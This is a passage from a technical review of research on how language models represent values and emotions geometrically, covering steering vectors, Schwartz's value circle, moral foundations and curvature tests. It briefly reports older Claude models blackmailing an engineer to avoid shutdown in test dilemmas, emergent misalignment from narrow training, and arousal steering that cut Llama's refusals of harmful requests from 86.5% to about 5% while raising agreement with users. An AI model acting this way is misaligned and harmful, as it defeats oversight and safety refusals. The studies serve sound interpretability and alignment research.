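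To measure the movement, they put about 1,000 words into a neutral sentence and into five others that drew attention to such things as feelings or typical situations. They subtracted each word's activation in the neutral sentence from its activation in another context. If r(w, c) is the activation for word w in context c, the displacement is

d(w, c) = r(w, c) − r(w, neutral)

Context moved words in many different directions, with the leading principal component accounting for only 7–15% of the variation in the displacements. This changed the distances between words, which would not have happened if every word had moved by the same amount in the same direction. Abstract words varied more in direction than concrete ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less, but these tendencies were modest, with rank correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 in size.

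The difference between two concepts, a and b, therefore changes with context:

r(a, c) − r(b, c) = [r(a, neutral) − r(b, neutral)] + [d(a, c) − d(b, c)]

The last bracket is zero only if context shifts both concepts by the same vector. This is a problem for the formula x = φ(z) + η(ξ), which assumes that context adds the same vector whatever the state of the concept. If context moves benevolence one way and power another, averaging over contexts gives a typical map that may not match the model's map in any particular conversation. Value words may be especially prone to this because they are abstract, although Hu and colleagues studied general vocabulary rather than values.

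Similarities among the movements of words in one model helped predict how unseen words moved in another, and different models arranged concepts in similar ways when given the same context. The researchers suggest that concepts are stable because their relations stay consistent. Their evidence is mostly agreement between models given the same context. This doesn't establish that the relations within one model stay consistent when the context changes, because the change could distort different models' maps in the same way.

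### Whether training one value moves its neighbours

Training offers an indirect test. If a model's values are connected, training that changes one of them should also change others nearby.

Some narrow training does have broad effects, as in the insecure-code experiments mentioned earlier. Betley, Tan and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment in 2025.

Good behaviour can also spread beyond the cases a model is trained on, but not with every kind of training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used a test in which older Claude models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and on stories about AI systems behaving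 well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

The documents a model was trained on earlier also affect how later training spreads. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents discussing a Model Spec, a description of how a model should behave, before the usual alignment training. Two models could end up with different values after identical alignment training, depending on which Model Spec the earlier documents discussed. If values have neighbours inside a model, which values are neighbours may depend partly on explanations the model has learned, rather than on a fixed arrangement.

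Neither broad nor narrow effects show how values are arranged geometrically. If values form a ring, strengthening benevolence should also strengthen universalism, weaken power, and leave values a quarter-turn away about the same. Emergent misalignment shows only that many kinds of behaviour get worse together. A single direction for good and bad conduct could produce that, and so could a shift towards a villain persona.

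Narrow effects are just as ambiguous. Training may teach a model to recognise a certain kind of test and respond well to it without changing its values. It may also change how later layers use a value representation without changing the representation itself. In both cases, the effects wouldn't spread to other values even if the values lay on a perfect ring. To learn how the values are arranged, researchers would have to train on one value and measure the changes in all the others, as some steering experiments do.

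### Stable concepts, unstable choices

Defenders of a value geometry can accept most of the evidence on unstable choices, because a model could have a stable representation of every value while the prompt determines which of them guides its answer. A novelist can understand ambition and loyalty well enough to write characters driven by either, and those characters' choices are weak evidence of what the novelist would choose. The circle that Rozen and colleagues found fits this account, since it appeared once the prompt named a value.

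The reply defends the structure, low-dimension and curvature claims as claims about recognition, but it defends the use claim less well. If context can put a model anywhere on the map, any choice fits some position, so researchers cannot use the map to predict a choice unless they can first read the model's position from its activations.

The unstable answers can be used to test this. Suppose that swapping two option labels reverses a model's choice between security and privacy. If the value content of the activations stays the same, the reversal arises later in the computation, for example from a bias towards the letter A, and the reply still holds. If the value content reverses too, the representation is also unstable. Shen and colleagues looked only at answer probabilities and written text, so their results can't distinguish these two cases.

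## Whether the arrangement inside models matches theories of human values

The pattern of which values go together in a model may be stable even if the model's choices change with the wording of a question. Several research groups have compared such patterns with psychologists' theories of human values. Schwartz's circle allows a more precise test than Moral Foundations Theory because it specifies how similar every pair of values should be, while Moral Foundations Theory predicts only two groups.

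### Twenty value vectors and a circle

Abootorabi and colleagues ran the largest test of the circle. They built twenty value vectors from pairs of answers, nearly all of which came from a collection of 9,324 arguments from sources such as political discussions and newspaper editorials. Annotators had marked the values behind each argument. To make each pair, the researchers turned an argument's conclusion into a question, used its supporting reason as the value-aligned answer, and had a language model write the neutral answer. They then sampled 200 pairs per value and held back a tenth for testing.

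Four of the seven steering methods start from the activations for the two kinds of answer. The simplest takes the difference between the average activations. Another does the subtraction on the features of a sparse autoencoder and drops any feature that both kinds of answer share. The other three methods use the model's output to find a vector that, when added, makes the model prefer the value-aligned answer.

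To compare the results with Schwartz's circle, the researchers centred the twenty vectors, scaled them to length one and computed the cosine similarity of each of the 190 pairs. They ranked the pairs twice, by measured similarity and by the similarity the circle predicts, which is cos(18° × k) for values k steps apart, then correlated the two rankings. As a baseline, they did the same with raw activations, meaning the average activation for the value-aligned answers alone.

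| Vectors | Qwen3.5-9B, base | Qwen3.5-9B, instruction-tuned | Llama 3.1 8B, base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw activations | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Optimised on behaviour (three methods) | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.11 |
| Many small steps through activation space | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Rotation | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Mean difference | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Sparse features | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

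Subtracting the neutral answers makes the circle clearer than it is in the raw activations. The circle is almost absent from the vectors optimised on behaviour, probably because those methods can return any direction that flips the answer, even one the model doesn't use to represent the value.

On the Qwen base model, the vectors that didn't form the circle steered their target value about as well as the others. They raised the share of value-aligned choices by 5.5 to 9.6 percentage points, compared with 9.4 to 11.7 for the activation-based methods. A researcher can therefore make a model favour security without finding a vector that resembles the one for conformity. This did not hold on Llama 3.1 8B, where three of the four activation-based methods raised the share by 17.6 to 19.9 points and the remaining methods raised it by 6.0 to 7.5.

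### How good a match is 0.51?

A rank correlation of 0.51 explains about 26% of the variation in the ranks. Abootorabi and colleagues point out that questionnaire data from people also only approximate the circle, so a perfect score is not a realistic target. But the ring they measured is also weak. They took the average cosine between subdivisions of the same value, such as power over people and power over resources, and subtracted the average cosine between values in opposing groups. The difference was 0.40 for the sparse vectors, compared with about 1.6 for a perfect ring.

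The reported p-value for the 0.51 correlation, below 10⁻¹³, is too small to take literally because the standard test behind it treats the 190 pairs as independent observations, although they all come from just twenty vectors. A slight error in the vector for tradition, for example, would change nineteen pairs. A test that shuffles the value labels would avoid this problem, but the appendices contain none. Such a test would probably still support the circle, because shuffling the labels of twenty centred vectors should mostly give correlations within about 0.15 of zero. A correlation of 0.51 is therefore very unlikely to be luck. The 0.22 for raw activations is weaker evidence.

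The result also holds on new material. The correlation for sparse vectors on Qwen was 0.45 with pairs that did not overlap with the original ones, and 0.44 after a model paraphrased every question and answer.

A more serious worry is that many arguments carry several labels. The 9,324 arguments produced 25,517 question pairs, so each argument served as an example of at least 2.7 values on average. If annotators often mark the same argument as both benevolence and universalism, the vectors for those two values are partly averages over the same texts and will be similar no matter how the model represents the values. Shuffling the labels would not reveal this, because the overlap is a real pattern in the labels.

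To test whether arguments labelled with more than one value inflate the correlation, Abootorabi and colleagues chose arguments with a single label wherever they could. Some values had too few, so only about half of the new sample was single-label. On Qwen, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.31 for sparse vectors and from 0.46 to 0.32 for mean differences. On Llama, the mean-difference score fell less, from 0.50 to 0.43. The researchers note that the raw-activation baseline fell as well, from 0.22 to 0.12 on Qwen, and suggest that the different mix of texts explains part of the drop. But raw activations average over the same texts, so shared arguments would inflate their score too, and the baseline's fall is weak support for that explanation. A sample with no multi-label arguments might lower the correlation further.

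The study also does not use text embeddings as a baseline. Embeddings recover much the same dimensions, so it is unclear whether the activations contain anything about values beyond the meaning of the texts.

### Bigger models, tuned models

Abootorabi and colleagues compared fourteen models using mean differences. Within each family, larger models matched the circle better. The correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.46 between the 0.8-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, from 0.13 to 0.41 between the 1-billion and 12-billion versions of Gemma 3, and from 0.24 to 0.33 between the 7-billion and 32-billion versions of Qwen2.5.

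Larger models do not reliably score higher than smaller ones from other families. Gemma-4-31B, one of the strongest open models in the comparison, scored 0.38, while Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.41. Qwen2.5-32B did no better than Qwen3.5-2B. Small differences between models may not mean much, because Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.37 in this comparison and 0.50 in the comparison of methods. Both comparisons used the same kind of vector, and the gap is unexplained.

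Instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, weakened the match for every activation-based method. Abootorabi and colleagues interpret this as post-training eroding a structure that the base model had learned, but they compared only one model, Qwen3.5-9B, before and after tuning. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison for moral foundations in seven pairs of models. In Qwen2.5-7B, tuning made all five foundations harder to separate from non-moral text. It made care much easier to separate in Llama 3.1 8B, and sanctity much easier in Mistral 7B. This is a different measure from matching a circle, but the results suggest that the weaker match in Qwen3.5-9B may reflect how its developer trains assistants.

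### Does steering one value move its neighbours?

If the circle matters for behaviour, steering a model towards benevolence should also raise universalism and lower power. For all 380 ordered pairs of different values, Abootorabi and colleagues steered the model towards the first value and measured how much more often it chose answers aligned with the second.

Some vectors strongly affect every value, and some values are easy to raise with any vector. To remove both influences, the researchers subtracted each vector's average effect and each value's average responsiveness. They then averaged the remaining effects at each distance around the circle, from one step to ten, and measured how consistently the average fell as the distance grew. A perfectly steady decline scores 1. On Qwen3.5-9B's base model, the activation-based methods scored between 0.33 and 0.83 and the behaviour-optimised methods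 between 0.08 and 0.20. On Llama 3.1 8B, the activation-based methods scored between 0.43 and 0.99 and the behaviour-optimised methods scored below zero.

This is the best evidence so far that Schwartz's arrangement shows up in what a steered model chooses. But a negative number after the subtraction means only that a value rose less than expected, so it doesn't show that steering towards benevolence made the model reject power. The multi-label arguments may also affect the results, since an argument marked with two values can help build the vector for one and then appear in the test for the other. The single-label check covered only the geometry of the vectors, not the effects of steering.

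The researchers also argue that how closely a set of vectors matches the circle predicts these spillovers better than how strongly the set steers the model. Across fourteen combinations of method and model, the match with the circle correlated at 0.84 with their main measure of spillover, and steering strength correlated at 0.78. Fourteen data points are far too few to tell these correlations apart. On a second measure, based on Schwartz's groups of values, the gap between the correlations was wider, at 0.18.

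The spillovers do not require a curved structure either. Steering along straight directions also produces side effects that grow with the cosine between the directions, so if the cosines follow the circle, the side effects should too.

### Ten values from ordinary conversations

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, also tested Schwartz's theory, but used 26,334 questions that people had asked chatbots. They collected a model's answers both with no instructions and with a prompt telling it to prioritise one of Schwartz's ten values. For each value, GPT-4o-mini judged which answers expressed it. In each condition, they then subtracted the average activation for answers that didn't express the value from the average for those that did, which gave two vectors per value.

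The two vectors for each value partly overlapped. The researchers split them into a shared axis, roughly midway between the two, and a difference axis perpendicular to it. At layer 14 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two principal components captured 72.5% of the variation among the ten shared axes. Ten unrelated directions would spread almost evenly over the nine dimensions that remain after centring, so two components would capture about 2/9, or 22%. This is good evidence for the structure and low-dimension claims, at least for ten averaged axes in one model.

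In the plot of those two components, the values fall largely into Schwartz's four broad groups. The difference axes show no such arrangement, and their leading components capture less of the variation. The change from the uninstructed vector to the prompted one is similar for all ten values, with an average cosine of 0.48. Han and colleagues link this common change to following instructions. The arrangement therefore seems to lie in what the two conditions share, and a researcher who studied only the effect of the prompt would miss it.

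The fit to the circle is weaker than the plot suggests. Han and colleagues rotated and scaled each map to match Schwartz's circle as closely as possible, then measured the share of the variation that the match explained:

| Ten values | Shared axes | Random directions | Shuffled labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

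The shared axes beat the shuffled labels in all three models, which suggests that the order of the values isn't arbitrary. But they clearly beat random directions, which contain no information about values, only in Qwen2.5-7B. This is probably because random points tend to spread out evenly, so they resemble a ring more than clustered points do, regardless of their labels. When the values were merged into Schwartz's four groups, the fit was 0.60 to 0.71, but random directions reached 0.53 to 0.56 because four points are easy to rotate into a rough square.

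These vectors are more credible because they can steer a model's answers. Adding them to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct raised its scores for the intended value on Schwartz's questionnaires by about two points on a six-point scale. Vectors computed from English answers also worked on Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean versions, so they capture more than a set of English words. They may still capture only what the values mean. Han and colleagues call the vectors from uninstructed answers "intrinsic", but these vectors distinguish answers that express a value from answers that don't, which is different from measuring how highly the model ranks that value.

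### The missing split between moral foundations

Moral Foundations Theory has matched the arrangement inside models less well than Schwartz's circle has. Yu and colleagues compiled about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each of five foundations by expanding a published set with a language model, under human review. They also used a set of scenarios describing breaches of social convention that are not moral wrongs. For each foundation, they subtracted the average activation for the convention scenarios from the average for that foundation's scenarios.

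The researchers tested the resulting directions on Reddit posts labelled by human annotators, which is a harder test than new sentences in the original style. In all seven base models, all five directions separated posts about their own foundation from control posts, but only modestly. In a typical base model, a randomly chosen post about authority scored higher on the authority direction than a control post 61% of the time, compared with 56% for loyalty and 50% expected by chance. These figures somewhat overstate the separation, because the researchers considered only layers where it ran in the expected direction and chose the one where it was largest. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the separation was reversed in a third of the layers.

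The arrangement of the foundations did not match the theory. In all fourteen models, base and tuned, loyalty and authority were close together, as the theory predicts. But sanctity, which the theory groups with them, was separate in twelve models. Fairness was also closer to authority than to care in twelve models, although the theory pairs fairness with care.

Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of the split either. With only ten possible groupings to compare, the permutation test could not give a p-value below 0.10, but the p-values for OLMo-2 1B were well above that minimum. They were at least 0.40 at every layer, so the theory's grouping never ranked higher than fourth. The larger OLMo-2 7B gave values of 0.30 or more. The most persistent pattern was a pairing of care with sanctity, which appeared in 10 of the small model's 16 layers, whereas Yu and colleagues mostly found sanctity on its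 own. Neither study found the predicted groups, but they differ on which groups appear instead.

Abootorabi and colleagues report a positive result. Cosines between mean-difference vectors were about 0.10 higher, on average, for foundations in the same group than for foundations in different groups. The paper gives no p-value, and a permutation test could not have produced one below 0.067, because six foundations divide into a pair and a group of four in only fifteen ways. Abootorabi and colleagues also group the foundations differently, counting proportionality, one half of the old fairness foundation, as binding. This version of the split may suit language models better, since Yu and colleagues found fairness close to authority in most models.

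### What the moral directions share

The moral foundations have something in common inside a model, even if they don't form the expected groups. Reblitz-Richardson found an average cosine of 0.26 for moral directions and 0.013 for the directions of six non-moral concepts: sentiment, formality of style, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Each concept had the same number of examples and its own matched neutral sentences.

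The matching was essential. When Reblitz-Richardson compared six non-moral concepts with one shared pool of neutral sentences, the average cosine between their directions rose to 0.53, twice the moral figure, because every direction then included the same shift away from those sentences. Studies that reuse one control set for all their values can produce a large "common value component" in this way.

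Moral sentences are often emotional, so the shared component might track emotional charge in general. Reblitz-Richardson says testing this would require matched pairs of emotional but non-moral sentences, which the study did not include.

The directions also depend heavily on the texts used to compute them. Reblitz-Richardson recomputed them from thirty published vignettes, five for each foundation, and compared the two versions in OLMo-2 7B. The old and new directions for the same foundation had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.21, lower than the average of about 0.4 between different foundations within the original dataset, computed by the same method. Five vignettes make a noisy average, so some disagreement was inevitable, but a map of values drawn from one dataset still needs checking against a second.

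The shared component forms early in training. In checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, the average cosine between the foundations' directions rose from 0.06 at the start to 0.34 after 5,000 training steps, then fell to 0.29 by step 36,000 as the foundations became a little more distinct. Yu and colleagues found all five directions in models that had no assistant training. Both results suggest that the structure comes from ordinary text.

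Yu and colleagues also showed that the directions affect models' answers. They steered all fourteen models along the five foundation directions at seven strengths and gave them a moral foundations questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the foundation's score rose almost in proportion to the steering strength. Steering with just ten sparse-autoencoder features had a stronger effect than steering with the full vector in 17 of 20 cases. Steering along the foundation directions also changed the models' answers about Schwartz's values and politics, in line with the association psychologists find between the binding foundations and conservatism. This links the two theories, though questionnaire answers may be a poor guide to what a model does elsewhere.

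### Are dilemmas the sum of their parts?

If values are straight directions that add up, a model's representation of a text in which care conflicts with authority should contain both the care direction and the authority direction. Reblitz-Richardson tested this with 300 short dilemmas, twenty for each of the fifteen pairs of moral foundations. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours of agony.

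For each pair of foundations, a linear probe learned a direction that separates the dilemmas from matched neutral sentences. The two component foundations span a plane, and the test measures how much of the dilemma direction lies in it:

S = (length of the part of the dilemma direction that lies in the plane)²

The dilemma direction has length one, so S is 1 if the direction lies in the plane and 0 if it is perpendicular to the plane. In OLMo-2 1B, S averaged 0.12 at each pair's best layer, compared with 0.04 for planes spanned by two foundations that were not in the dilemma and about 0.001 for random directions. The two foundations in the dilemma contributed about equally in most cases.

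Dilemmas that shared a foundation also had more similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.27, compared with 0.20 for dilemmas that shared none. A permutation test gave a p-value of 0.0001. The test had plenty of power here because fifteen labels can be shuffled in a huge number of ways.

A dilemma's direction is partly built from the directions of its components, but 88% of it lies outside them. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that this remainder represents the conflict itself. Some of it probably comes from differences in the writing, since the dilemmas are miniature stories and the foundation directions come from plain statements. Some must also be noise, because each dilemma probe learned 2,048 weights from only sixteen pairs of sentences. The experiment supports adding value directions only as a rough approximation of how a model represents a conflict.

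### A perfect circle would still fit on two flat axes

Suppose a future study repeated the comparison with Schwartz's circle and got a correlation of 1. The structure claim would then be secure, but the curvature claim would be no further along. The reason is a standard identity. For two values at angles a and b on the circle,

cos(a − b) = cos a × cos b + sin a × sin b

The left side is the similarity that the circle predicts. The right side comes from giving each value two coordinates, cos a on one straight axis and sin a on another, then multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. The two independent sliders described earlier could therefore produce exactly the table of cosines that Abootorabi and colleagues used as their target.

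Distinguishing a circular arrangement of values from two independent scales would require texts that appeal to a value only mildly or to several values at once, but these studies reduce each value to a single average. The studies of moral foundations don't test for curvature either, because they fit one straight direction to each foundation. Reblitz-Richardson notes that linear probes could miss a curved representation altogether.

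### Only open models

All four studies used only models whose weights anyone can download. Abootorabi and colleagues used versions of Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Falcon with up to 32 billion parameters. Han and colleagues mainly used two Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B. Yu and colleagues used models as large as Llama 3.1 70B, and Reblitz-Richardson used three models from Ai2's OLMo family, the largest with about 7 billion parameters.

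Outsiders can't repeat the measurements on closed models such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, because the companies provide a model's text but not its activations. Gurnee and colleagues could trace the character-counting curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku because they did the work inside Anthropic. Extrapolating the results to closed models would be risky. The match with Schwartz's circle improves with size within a model family, but it differs between families. It also fell after instruction tuning in the one model where researchers checked, and the closed models that people use have all had extensive training of that kind.

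## Whether the structure is curved: methods of measurement and the evidence from emotions

Two straight axes can reproduce any flat ring of averages, so a list of value names is not enough to test for curvature. The test also requires texts that differ by degrees and independent measurements of where each text belongs. Psychologists have made such measurements for emotions, and several research groups have used them to study how language models represent emotion.

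### Emotions as a stand-in for values

People have rated thousands of words on two continuous scales, valence (pleasantness) and arousal (intensity or energy). Joy is pleasant and energetic, relief is pleasant and calm, and anger is unpleasant and energetic. In 1980 the psychologist James Russell arranged emotions around a circle on these two axes. Choi and Weber (2026) explain in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* that many psychologists now describe a V instead, because strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant feelings both tend to be intense. Neutral feeling is at the point of the V, and the two arms lead to emotions such as joy and anger.

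If emotions lay on a curved set, that would make a curved set of values more plausible, but it wouldn't establish it, because emotions and values are different kinds of thing. An emotion is a state that someone is in at a particular time, while a value is a standard for ranking actions. A person can value security for a lifetime and rarely feel afraid. They also have opposites for different reasons. Joy and sadness are opposites because one feels good and the other bad, whereas power and benevolence are opposites because actions that serve one tend to work against the other.

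### The same two axes in Claude and in open models

The most extensive study of emotion inside a language model is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which examined Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotions, 205,200 in total. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the main directions of variation found in emotionally neutral texts.

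The first principal component of the 171 vectors ran from fear to joy and accounted for 26% of the variation. The second separated calm states from excited ones and accounted for 15% (these shares are 27% and 14% in other figures in the paper). For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the first component correlated at 0.81 with valence and the second at 0.66 with arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues don't consider this surprising and expect a simple text embedding model to show something similar.

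Hollowell repeated the procedure on the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, which has had no assistant training (*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, 2026), then extended it to six Gemma 2 models (*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, 2026). Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues ran a smaller version, with nine stories per emotion, on two other open models (*Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, 2026).

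| Model | Share of first two components | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% and 15% | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B, base | 27% and 13% | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| All six Gemma 2 models | 27–32% and 13–14% | 0.71 to 0.78 | 0.36 to 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B, best layer | not given | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, best layer | not given | 0.83 | 0.41 |

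Valence is therefore a robust finding, but much of it is present before the model's first layer. When Hollowell averaged the fixed vectors that Gemma 2 27B assigns to input tokens, the first component correlated at 0.48 with human ratings of valence. The correlation with arousal was only 0.18, so most of that axis must come from the model's layers.

Arousal is also less stable, which matters because a ring or a V needs two reliable axes. Hollowell did not count arousal as replicated in Gemma 2 27B. It lined up with the second component only in the later layers, and only when the analysis included all 171 emotions rather than the 45 with ratings. In the study by van der Ben and colleagues, the correlations for arousal exceeded 0.4 with stories written by Gemma-4-E4B, but were at most 0.21 in both models with stories written by Apertus-8B.

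In Gemma-4-E4B, the first component's correlation with valence peaked in the first half of the network and then fell sharply, while the similarities among the emotion vectors changed much less. A weak correlation at one layer may therefore mean only that valence is no longer the largest source of variation there.

The emotion directions also affect what a model chooses. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64 and converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector at the words that described an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

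These experiments are evidence of a reliable structure in the activations, but they do not test whether it is curved. Two components account for only about 40% of the variation. The remaining 60% could include curvature, or it could just reflect differences between particular emotions, such as envy and fear.

### Path lengths against straight lines

One way to look for a bend is to compare two methods for drawing maps. Classical multidimensional scaling (MDS) starts from a table of distances between every pair of items and looks for coordinates that reproduce them as straight-line distances. It squares the distances and centres the table:

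B = −½ J D² J

Here D² is the table of squared distances, and multiplying by J on both sides subtracts the row and column averages. If the original distances are straight-line distances, B holds the dot products between the centred points. The leading eigenvectors of B, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, then give the coordinates.

Isomap links each item only to its nearest neighbours, replaces every other distance with the length of the shortest route through those links, and then applies classical MDS to the resulting distances.

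If five points are spaced evenly around a half-circle of radius 1, neighbours are 0.77 apart and the two ends are 2 apart. In one dimension, MDS shows the half-circle edge-on, with the points at −1, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1, so the outer points look crowded. Isomap measures the distance between the ends by adding the four steps between neighbours, which gives 3.06, and spaces the five points evenly along a line. In two dimensions, MDS can draw the half-circle exactly, and Isomap loses its advantage.

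Choi and Weber applied both methods to emotions in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. They used GoEmotions, a collection of 58,009 Reddit comments that human annotators labelled using 27 emotion categories and a neutral one. The models had to name the emotion in each comment, and the researchers kept the activations for correct answers, averaged over the tokens of the prompt. They included every category with at least 100 correct answers: 20 categories for Gemma and 16 for Mistral.

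The study measured the distance between two emotions by training a linear classifier to tell them apart and taking its accuracy on new comments. It then drew a two-dimensional MDS map for each layer, rotated and scaled the map to fit human ratings of valence and arousal, and tested the fit with 2,000 random permutations. The fit was significant in 36 of 42 layers in Gemma and 17 of 32 in Mistral, and in 34 of 80 when the test was repeated on LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. Chance alone would produce about two significant layers in Gemma, two in Mistral and four in LLaMA.

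Choi and Weber compared MDS with Isomap using trustworthiness, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a map places items close together that were not originally neighbours. In one dimension, Isomap scored on average 0.155 higher than MDS in Gemma and 0.099 higher in Mistral. With two to eight dimensions, the difference never exceeded 0.03 in either direction. The half-circle produces the same pattern, and Choi and Weber attribute theirs to the V.

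They also measured how many dimensions the emotions filled, using the participation ratio:

(sum of the eigenvalues)² / (sum of the squared eigenvalues)

The participation ratio equals 1 if all the variation lies along one axis, and it equals the number of axes if the variation is spread evenly. The ratio was about 17 in Gemma, where 20 emotions allow at most 19, and between 9 and 14 in Mistral, where the maximum is 15. Choi and Weber conclude that the space is "almost Euclidean", with a modest curvature that doesn't make methods that assume a flat space useless.

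### When classifier accuracy stands in for distance

The weak point of this study is that it measures distance by a classifier's accuracy, which cannot exceed 100%. Once two emotions are easy to tell apart, moving them further apart barely changes the accuracy. This ceiling (saturation) can make a straight arrangement look bent.

Suppose three emotions lie on a straight line, two units apart, and the comments for each scatter around its position with a standard deviation of one. The best possible classifier separates neighbouring emotions with 84% accuracy and the two outer emotions with 98%. If we treat these accuracies as distances, the route through the middle emotion is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 long and the direct route is 0.98. The three points then form a triangle with a 71-degree angle at the middle emotion, and the route through the middle is 1.72 times as long as the direct one.

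Choi and Weber compared path lengths with straight-line distances in the same way. In Gemma the ratio ranged from 1.00 at the tenth percentile to 1.80 at the ninetieth. Saturation alone could produce such numbers, because Gemma's classifiers averaged more than 90% accuracy in every layer. Even emotions with no arrangement would produce them, because if every pair were equally easy to separate, pairs that Isomap linked would have a ratio of 1 and pairs two links apart would have a ratio of 2. In Mistral the range was 0.80 to 1.42. No path is shorter than the straight line between its ends, so the ratios below 1 must come from approximations in the procedure.

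Saturation also inflates the participation ratio. Twenty points that are all equally far apart spread evenly over 19 dimensions, whatever they represent. A ratio of 17 may therefore reflect how often the classifiers succeeded rather than how many dimensions emotion has. Saturation undermines the evidence for a flat, high-dimensional space as much as the evidence for a bend.

Choi and Weber define distance as accuracy, but they call the input to Isomap |d′| without defining the symbol, so it is unclear which measure they used. In signal detection theory, d′ measures separation and keeps growing as accuracy approaches 100%, so using it would undo much of the distortion. But it becomes unreliable when accuracy is near 100%. The smallest comparisons in Gemma had about 40 test comments, too few to tell 97% accuracy from 99%.

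An appendix repeats part of the analysis with cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the average activations, which does not depend on a classifier. The MDS maps still grouped similar emotions and matched human ratings. But the appendix does not repeat the comparison with Isomap, so this check supports the agreement with valence and arousal but not the bend. Rerunning Isomap on cosine distance would also require taking the square root of each distance first. For vectors of length one, 1 minus the cosine is half the squared straight-line distance, and squaring exaggerates long distances, which could hide a real bend.

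The V could also be real without the model's representation being curved. Choi and Weber ran one-dimensional Isomap on the human ratings alone and got the same kind of smooth sequence of emotions. Those ratings are points on a flat plane with axes for valence and arousal, and they form a V because few emotions are both neutral and intense. A model with independent straight axes for valence and arousal would also show a V if given the same emotions.

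The maps also leave out many of the comments that could show what lies between emotions. Gemma named the right emotion for only about 19% of comments and Mistral for about 14%, and the maps include only those comments. When a model confused two emotions, its activation tended to lie closer to the boundary between them. Activations from ambiguous comments therefore seem to fall between the clusters, and a study of curvature would need to include them.

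Choi and Weber also tried to use the V for steering. They reasoned that pushing LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct directly from joy to anger would take it off the V, and that going through neutral might keep its writing coherent. Three people rated the coherence of the resulting angry sentences on a ten-point scale, and the average was 2.5 for the direct push and 2.4 for the detour. This is weak evidence against the V, because the detour used one vector towards neutral and another towards anger, and if the two were added together, they made a single straight push.

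### How round is the circle?

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) report in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* that emotions form a circle in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. They computed a vector for each of the 27 emotions in GoEmotions by subtracting the average activation for neutral comments. They asked each model to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal. They then combined the leading principal components of the emotion vectors into the two directions that best predicted those ratings. The emotions' positions along these directions correlated with the ratings at 0.96 or 0.97 for valence and between 0.79 and 0.87 for arousal.

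To measure roundness, Sun and colleagues fitted a circle to the 27 points and divided the points' average distance from its centre by the standard deviation of those distances. A perfect circle would score infinitely high. The scores were 4.08 for Llama, 3.13 for Qwen3-8B and 2.76 for Qwen3-14B. The paper gives no baseline for comparison. Points spread evenly over a filled disc with radius 1 have an average distance of 2/3 from the centre and a standard deviation of about 0.24, so they score 2.83. By this measure, the emotions in Qwen3-14B are no more like a ring than a filled disc is. Llama's score is higher, but with only 27 points it still needs to be tested against chance.

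The choice of emotions also helps to leave the centre of the circle empty. Llama rated none of the 27 words between −0.3 and 0.5 for valence, and the researchers chose the axes to reproduce such ratings. They point out that the method does not guarantee a circle, because the vectors come from Reddit comments while the ratings come from single words. But without comments that express mild or mixed feelings, the empty centre shows little about how the model would represent those feelings.

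The steering results are more informative. Steering Llama towards positive valence made its writing more pleasant, and steering it towards negative valence made its writing less pleasant by about the same amount. Both also made the writing more intense, by 0.49 and 0.22 points on a five-point scale. A V-shaped structure would produce this increase, since both of its arms lead to intense emotions. Sun and colleagues instead suggest that strongly pleasant and unpleasant words tend to be intense in language generally, which would not require a curve inside the model.

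Changing arousal also affected how often Llama refused harmful requests. On the HarmBench test, it refused 86.5% of them without steering, 59.5% with a push of 0.30 towards high arousal and about 5% with a push of 0.45. However, pushes of 0.45 along the arousal axis also made between 29% and 71% of the output abnormal. Higher arousal made Llama agree more often with users' stated opinions as well. Pushes in random directions had little effect on either behaviour.

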